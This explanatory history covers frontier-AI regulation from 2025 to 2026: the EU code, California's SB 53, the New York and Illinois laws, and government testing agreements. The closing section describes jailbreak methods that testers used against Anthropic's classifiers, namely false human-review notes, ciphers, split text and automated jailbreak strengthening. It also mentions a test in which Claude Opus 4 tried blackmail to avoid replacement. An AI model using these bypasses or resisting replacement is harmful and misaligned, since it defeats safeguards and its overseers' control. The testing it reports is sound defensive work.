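Anthropic's existing policy would have supplied much of the framework. Its CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds could have served as tiers, with CBRN-4 as the tier the model had not reached. But Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for CBRN-4 and would have had to outline them. It would also have needed to make "significantly help" measurable, for which the limits it calculated before its uplift trial, 2.8 and 5 times, might have been enough.

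The code recommends uplift trials, among other test methods. It treats a large enough sample as a sign of sound testing, so the small groups in Anthropic's trial would have been a weakness. Anthropic would also have needed qualified independent evaluators with access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards.

The result was an uplift of 2.53 times, about a tenth below the 2.8 limit. The code has no rule for activating safeguards as a precaution, but the safety margin could lead to the same outcome. Anthropic could have concluded that the gap was too small, applied its ASL-3 safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Another developer could have decided that the same gap was large enough and released the model without extra safeguards. It would have had to persuade the AI Office that a gap of a tenth was sufficient, despite the trial's wide margins of error.

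By the day of release, the AI Office would have received:

- a detailed justification of the decision to go ahead, and the foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer hold
- all the test results relevant to the risk, including any that Anthropic kept from the public, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- an estimate of the risk both with safeguards and with the model's full abilities drawn out
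- the safeguards and their known limitations, along with any available reports from outside evaluators
- an outline of how Anthropic expected to develop the model over the next six months

Anthropic could have submitted the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believed the company was acting in good faith, but it would have had to send an interim version containing the justification without delay. Anthropic could also have removed anything that US national security law required it to withhold, which might have included some of the government's findings on nuclear weapons.

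The public would have seen much less. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The report summary needs to describe results and safeguards only at a high level. Anthropic's system card already contained test scores and the company's reasoning, so the code would not have required it to publish more than it did in May. CSET criticised the limited disclosure because it leaves outsiders little to examine. The code would have mattered more for a developer that published no safety information, since the AI Office at least would have received a report.

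### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI as signatories. The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April, but none of the companies no longer listed was a leading developer of frontier models.

OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

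xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. This means that a company whose silence about Grok 4 had drawn harsh criticism in July accepted the part of the code that deals with dangerous capabilities.

Meta refused to sign the code. In a statement on 18 July, Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

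Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign the code. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission (2025) said that developers that did not sign would have to report their own measures and show how these met the law. It suggested that they compare their measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. They could also expect more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models for testing. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but would then be in the same position as Meta.

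### When the duties applied

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. Of the four models that prompted warnings that summer, only GPT-5 came out after the duties began. The developers of the other three had the extra two years, though companies often replace models within months.

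Full compliance with the code on release day was unrealistic even for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. A framework approved two weeks before release would have had to be ready by 24 July, when the code was only two weeks old. The Commission anticipated this problem and said it would presume good faith and not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time to implement them.

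During the first year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", the term used in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Developers sent the office information, and its staff discussed with them how to improve their assessments and safeguards. Developers had legal duties in August 2025, but the Commission could not yet penalise those that ignored them.

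### Whether the warnings shaped the code

Most of the code's content predates the companies' warnings. A public consultation closed in September 2024, and the Commission appointed the chairs of the drafting groups that autumn. The AI Act had called for a final version by 2 May 2025, almost three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, but the drafters missed that deadline. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's warnings came after publication, so only Anthropic's could have influenced the text.

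The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), completed in December 2024, already proposed the code's central idea of "if-then" requirements, under which a developer that found a certain capability in a model would have to apply certain safeguards. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March 2025, already included uplift studies, outside testing and safety margins for abilities that tests might miss.

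Any influence from Anthropic's announcement should therefore appear in the changes between March and July. Several of these changes gave developers more freedom:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least level 3 on RAND's scale | A goal chosen by the developer, with a list of measures to meet it |
| Models that can skip some requirements | Only those derived directly from a model assessed under the code | Any model that is no riskier than a suitable reference model, which can predate the code |
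| Employees who report risks to the AI Office | A separate commitment not to retaliate | No retaliation, as one example of a healthy risk culture |

The security level comes from the list of commitments in the European Commission's third draft and was stricter than the roughly level 2 that Google DeepMind promised for its first CBRN threshold. The final code still contains detailed security measures, and its safety commitments fell from 16 to ten partly because some were merged, so the changes do not prove that the code became weaker overall. But they are not what one would expect if Anthropic's warning had alarmed the drafters into tightening it.

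The change to the exemptions matters most for the models in this history. In March the drafters had worried that defining similar models too broadly could "open a big loop-hole". The final version lets a developer use a model released before 10 July 2025 for comparison, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 could qualify, even though Anthropic did not have to send the AI Office a report before releasing it. A developer could then skip independent testing and the public summary for a later model that was no more capable and no riskier than Opus 4.

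Any influence probably went mostly from the companies to the code. Their frameworks linked capability thresholds to safeguards before drafting began. One example in the third draft, a model that "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", closely resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold. The companies also took part in workshops with the drafters. The code added a regulator with a right to see the evidence.

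### Too heavy a burden, or too much freedom

Kaplan's complaint that the code exceeds the Act has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention six-monthly reports, forecasts of future capabilities or outside evaluators. But a guide to a law this vague has to add detail, and signing is voluntary. The Commission weakens this defence by encouraging companies that refuse to sign to measure themselves against the code anyway. In practice the code has become a benchmark for them too, although they can still argue for other methods.

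Some European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral later signed the code. The drafters responded to worries about the burden by saying that the work should be proportionate to the risk. Small companies can submit less detailed reports, and developers do not have to repeat assessments that are still valid. The drafters also assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

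In their July statement, the drafters warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures based on capability, or give developers a quick way to contest their classification. The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 FLOP as of 27 July 2026.

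The opposite objection is that the code leaves the most important judgement to the companies. CSET accepted that developers choose how much risk to tolerate, but argued that setting criteria in advance stops them from loosening the criteria just before a release. The protection is weaker than CSET suggested, because a developer can update its framework at any time if it explains the change and notifies the AI Office. The framework must be approved at least two weeks before release, but the code does not clearly prohibit a later amendment like the one Anthropic made eight days before releasing Opus 4. But it would have required Anthropic to explain its reasons to a regulator.

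The code's second draft required companies to define risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters dropped this requirement in March 2025. According to the notes to the European Commission's third draft, it contradicted the freedom the code gave companies to define tiers in different ways. That freedom is defensible while the science of testing is young, since a bad common threshold could be worse than several imperfect ones. But it makes the reports hard to compare, since the companies do not even measure uplift against the same baseline.

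Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office has staff who can challenge a company's reasoning. The code's drafters doubted that it had enough. They recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They cited the UK AI Security Institute as a model. Although it had no regulation to enforce, it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by hiring quickly and paying unusually high salaries for government.

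## June 2025 to early 2026: California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

California wrote its own law on frontier models the same summer the EU finished its code. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, each large developer sets its own capability thresholds, much as it would under the EU code, and the state can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own safety framework. A July 2025 draft would also have required developers to tell the state the first time a model reached a threshold, but the final law left out that requirement.

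### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June, less than four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the evidence on weapons risks from novices had grown since the March draft, and that companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". They cited Anthropic's warning in February that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, and its decision in May to apply them. They also noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered an alert for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had said in April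 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

The group placed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence" rather than treating these warnings as proof of danger. It noted that experts' estimates of when such harm might arrive ranged from months to decades. It borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led to describe the problem that a government may impose useless rules if it acts early, but may act too late if it waits for proof.

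The group recommended starting with rules that produce evidence. Developers would publish more about their tests and safeguards, outsiders would evaluate models, the law would protect whistleblowers, and governments would collect reports of incidents. This suited Newsom, who had asked in his veto message for rules based on evidence about where capabilities were heading. The group did not endorse a particular bill. It was also cautious about the companies' safety frameworks, writing that only time would show whether "these public declarations are matched by a level of actual accountability".

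### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency law

When the report came out, SB 53 was a much smaller bill. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state Senate had passed it 37 to 0.

On 9 July, SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill. They would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report the most serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, quoted the expert report's sentence about capability jumps and presented the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

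This version still did not mention capability thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis prepared for a hearing on 16 July, pointed out the omission. It cited the same Google and OpenAI statements as the expert report. Both companies had described the danger by saying how near a model was to a threshold, so a law that covered only their testing procedures would miss the most informative part of those statements. Published thresholds would also let outside experts test a model against them and check the developer's claim.

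Wiener agreed to amendments that would require a developer to publish its thresholds, explain how it tested for them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. When it released a model, the developer would have to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold and explain why it was going ahead. The first instance of "attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" would become a new kind of critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report to the Attorney General. From 2030, independent auditors would check each year whether developers were following their protocols. The committee chose that date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

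OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the next day. The new duty might not have applied even if it had been law. OpenAI treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it was, so it could have argued that the model had not "attained" any threshold. Anthropic could have made the same argument about Claude Opus 4. But a regulator could have disputed this argument, and a cautious company would probably have filed a report.

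By 5 September the bill had lost much of this. In a second analysis with the same title, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the requirement that developers publish their assessments of risk from internal use. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue above which a company counted as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The bill also no longer required developers to report a first threshold crossing, although the committee's list did not mention this change separately.

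### How far the warnings moved legislators

The companies' warnings influenced the contents of SB 53 more than whether California passed a law. Newsom had commissioned the expert report eight months before Anthropic's announcement, and Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since SB 1047. But the working group quoted the companies' statements, the committee's staff repeated the quotations as a reason to add thresholds, and the final law requires large developers to publish thresholds.

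The safeguards that companies activated as a precaution had less visible effect. The statements that persuaded the committee dated from the spring, when Google and OpenAI were describing models that had not yet reached a critical level. The committee cited the Claude Opus 4 system card, but for an experiment in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Its September analysis does not mention ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, though OpenAI had announced both as High in biology after the July hearing.

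The bill's findings became more tentative over the summer. The July text cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the final law replaced that phrase with "there is concern". Between the two versions, OpenAI activated its High safeguards twice and Google DeepMind warned about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Objections from business groups seem to have had more influence in those two months than the new warnings did.

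### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

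The heaviest duties fall only on large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model (such as its intended uses), report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state has little direct means of enforcing these duties against smaller ones.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected in a joint letter, reprinted by the Assembly committee, that the revenue test would miss dangerous models from small companies. They quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a counterexample. Newsom had made the same objection to SB 1047, and it applies more strongly to SB 53, which adds a revenue test to the same computing threshold. The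 Legislature partly conceded the point in its findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

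- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These limits are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but California's definition is narrow in other ways. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whereas the final law covers only attacks in which no human meaningfully supervises the model. If a criminal closely directed a model as it broke into a hospital's network, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, whatever the damage.

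The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion, like a similar one in SB 1047, is a rough test for uplift. A developer cannot rely on it just because a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer.

### What large developers must do

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, called a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds and how it tests for them, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and may change it at any time, but must publish any material change and the reasons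 for it within 30 days.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. SB 53 would have allowed it to make the same change and explain it three weeks after the launch. Anthropic might not have had to explain the change at all, since the law requires explanations only for material changes and Anthropic regarded this one as minor.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why, and keep the full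 version for five years.

This was close to existing practice at Anthropic and OpenAI. It would have made more difference to xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety information, and to Google, which published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. A large developer that does either with a model above the computing threshold is now breaking the law.

SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. A large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. The business groups thought the schedule unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the documents from Cal OES. The concern is fair because the agency is better known for handling wildfires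 and earthquakes, but the law requires summaries and requires the agency to restrict access to them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The table compares the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident with the version the Assembly committee considered in July, including the amendment on thresholds.

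| Final law | July 2025 version |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury" | The same events, whether or not anyone was hurt |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The same |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Also included loss of control that damaged property |
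| A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Any such deception outside a test |
| No equivalent | Reaching one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time |

Only the part about deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If someone stole the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under this definition until somebody was injured. A signatory of the EU code would have five days to report the same theft.

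Cal OES must review each report from a developer, and may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the agency must produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, so the public would see little of what the agency received during the law's first year.

### A developer bound by its own promises

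SB 53 is enforced mainly through civil penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

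Suppose a large developer finds in early 2026 that it can no longer rule out that a new model has crossed its biological threshold. SB 53 does not require it to notify anyone that day. If it is already using the model internally, its next summary to Cal OES, possibly three months later, should cover any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from that use. If it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its tests on or before the release date. It must also apply whatever safeguards its framework promises in that situation.

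The last duty depends on what the company wrote. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 called for activating ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in this situation. If the company had released such a model without them, the Attorney General would have had a fairly simple case. OpenAI's framework left the decision to its Safety Advisory Group, so a prosecutor would have had to show that the group had not followed its own process, which is much harder.

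A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less or by making its promises vaguer. The July draft would have partly addressed this by requiring auditors to report any part of a protocol that was too unclear to judge whether the developer had complied. Anthropic, however, argued in a letter supporting the bill that without a law, competing laboratories "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety" and disclosure programmes. Both effects are plausible, because SB 53 makes it harder to abandon a framework quietly but also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments from the next version.

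The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, at 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A large developer is more likely to worry about the publicity of a state lawsuit than about the money. The July draft allowed penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger, but it capped penalties for harmless, unknowing mistakes at $10,000 and gave developers 30 days to correct a first one. The final law has no such grace period, and the business groups objected that a company could face a $1 million penalty for "a possible paperwork error".

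### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders often cannot tell that a company has broken its framework, so the law relies on employees to report it. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors each quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

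SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Few employees fit that definition, but the law helps the others indirectly. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not be breaking any law, so ordinary whistleblower rules might not protect an employee who reported it. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework violates the law, so California's general whistleblower law should cover any employee who reports the violation.

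SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, which the Assembly committee noted leaves out auditors and the outside specialists who test models by attacking them. Yet outside firms such as Deloitte and SecureBio produced much of the most informative evidence about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025.

### Evidence without a required level of safety

The best argument for SB 53 is that in 2025 nobody could have written a good numerical threshold into law, since the companies themselves had not agreed on one. A legislature that picked a number would probably have picked a bad one, which would then have been slow to change. By making every large developer publish its thresholds and results, California could learn which approaches worked and which companies were falling behind, and could legislate again with better information. The law partly provides for this by requiring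 the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The July draft would have let the Attorney General make such changes by regulation, but under the final law the Legislature has to pass another bill.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with bills in New York and Michigan and found that legislators had turned towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

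The final law weakens this argument because it collects less evidence than its own rationale requires. The working group wanted incident reporting partly because, in other industries, it brings near misses to a government's attention, but SB 53 does not require developers to report most near misses. The group also called outside assessment "essential", arguing that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. Under the law, large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. In July the Assembly committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but lawmakers later removed from the bill the audits meant to prevent this.

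A deeper objection is that SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can lawfully release a model that it considers dangerous, as long as its framework permits the release and the developer describes the risk honestly. SB 1047 would have prohibited such a release if the risk was unreasonable. The Legislature acknowledged the limitation in its findings, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

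The law firm Akerman has likened the Illinois law, which takes the same approach, to securities regulation. The state makes the company disclose the facts and leaves the public to judge the product, "buyer beware". But an investor who reads a prospectus and buys anyway mostly risks their own money, while most people killed in a biological attack would never have used the model and could not have protected themselves by reading its system card. Disclosure can protect them only if someone with power over the developer, such as a legislature, a large customer or an insurer, acts on the information.

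### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The original version was tougher. According to the Assembly committee, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. They replaced a test based on the cost of computing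 with a $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

Unlike California, New York gave a regulator, its Department of Financial Services, broad power to make rules under the Act as well as to enforce it. The department, which oversees banking and insurance in the state, will have a dedicated office for this work. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the Act as closely tracking SB 53 while diverging in a few important ways. The rulemaking power is potentially the most important of these differences, though much will depend on how the department uses it.

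Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, a requirement that California had dropped. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), the results must be public. The audit requirement begins two years earlier than the one in California's July draft would have.

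*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to the three laws. The laws differ mainly in who checks compliance and how quickly a developer must report incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Largely the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier models; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
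| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there may be an imminent risk of death or serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
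| Enforced by | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The Illinois deadlines come from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which described the bill before it became law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework and audit requirements are in the second of the law's two waves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

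Like the rest of the model, the audits don't test whether a company's standards are strong enough. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies meet "their own standards". An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. The audits are still an improvement over California, where the Attorney General may never learn that a company skipped a test unless an employee comes forward.

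The three laws matter beyond their borders because a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports that the company described it as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states in effect set the national rule. Three nearly identical laws are easier to comply with than three different ones, which may partly explain OpenAI's support. The similarity also means that when California weakened its bill in the summer of 2025, it weakened the template for the other two states.

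### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's main budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 at the start of July, about a week before Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53. Wiener cited the vote in his announcement as support for accountability. Had the provision passed, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53, and would have had much less reason to spend the summer negotiating it.

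Trump tried again to block state AI laws by executive order on 11 December 2025, after California had signed its law and while New York's bill awaited Hochul's decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also warned against having 50 discordant sets of rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress had passed no statute on frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with.

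Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January as planned. The threat did not stop Illinois either. When Trump renewed it in June 2026, the Illinois bill's sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed it, according to Fortune (2026). The order may still have encouraged New York to stay close to California's text, since uniform state laws are harder to attack as a patchwork, but Hochul's stated reason was that New York's bill lacked specificity.

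A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, later followed the state laws closely on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to designate a federal incident reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, which developers may then choose to follow instead. A developer that chooses the federal rule and fails to meet it also breaks California law.

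## August 2024 to May 2026: governments test models by agreement

SB 53 lets California read developers' accounts of their tests, but it gives the state no means of testing a model itself. The US and British governments have specialist institutes that test models by agreement with developers. A developer lets the institute examine a model, usually before release, and the institute tells the developer what it found. The developer then decides what to fix and when to release the model. The institute cannot overrule these decisions or impose a penalty, and the developer can decline to submit its next model.

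### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the first two US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They came amid a growing push for regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same month. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

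| Date | Developers | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on tests and safeguards |
| By 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | An updated agreement covering scientific collaboration and tests before and after release |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release, targeted research, and support for testing in classified settings |

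In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Testing continued, and NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities, which included understanding how US AI compares with that of other countries.

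Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other parts of the government can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements".

xAI agreed to US testing in May 2026, ten months after it released Grok 4 without any safety information. Meta, the largest US developer that had refused to sign the EU code, does not appear in either of NIST's announcements of testing agreements.

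The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, narrowing its focus to security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be dropping bias and discrimination as priorities, and that this could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. The criticism is fair, but the change mattered little for capability thresholds, which concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure.

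### The models of 2025

The two institutes jointly tested Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic also promised the institutes a lightly redacted copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities. Anthropic's system card does not give the length of the tests or the institutes' findings, so readers cannot tell whether either government agreed that the model might have crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

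Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI and AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers to test. These are models that check Claude's conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic also provided versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the defences worked, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers could attack the unprotected model first and then adapt the attack to each added layer of defence.

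In one of the simpler attacks, the testers added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, which could get it past the early classifiers entirely. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or split dangerous text into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak encoded the whole exchange so that the classifiers missed it, which led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. The testers also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one by repeatedly changing it.

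These substantial results make it hard to dismiss voluntary testing as a formality. But Anthropic wrote that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, without saying which ones they found when. The tests clearly improved the ASL-3 safeguards at some point, though it is unclear how much they improved the version that protected Opus 4 on its first day.

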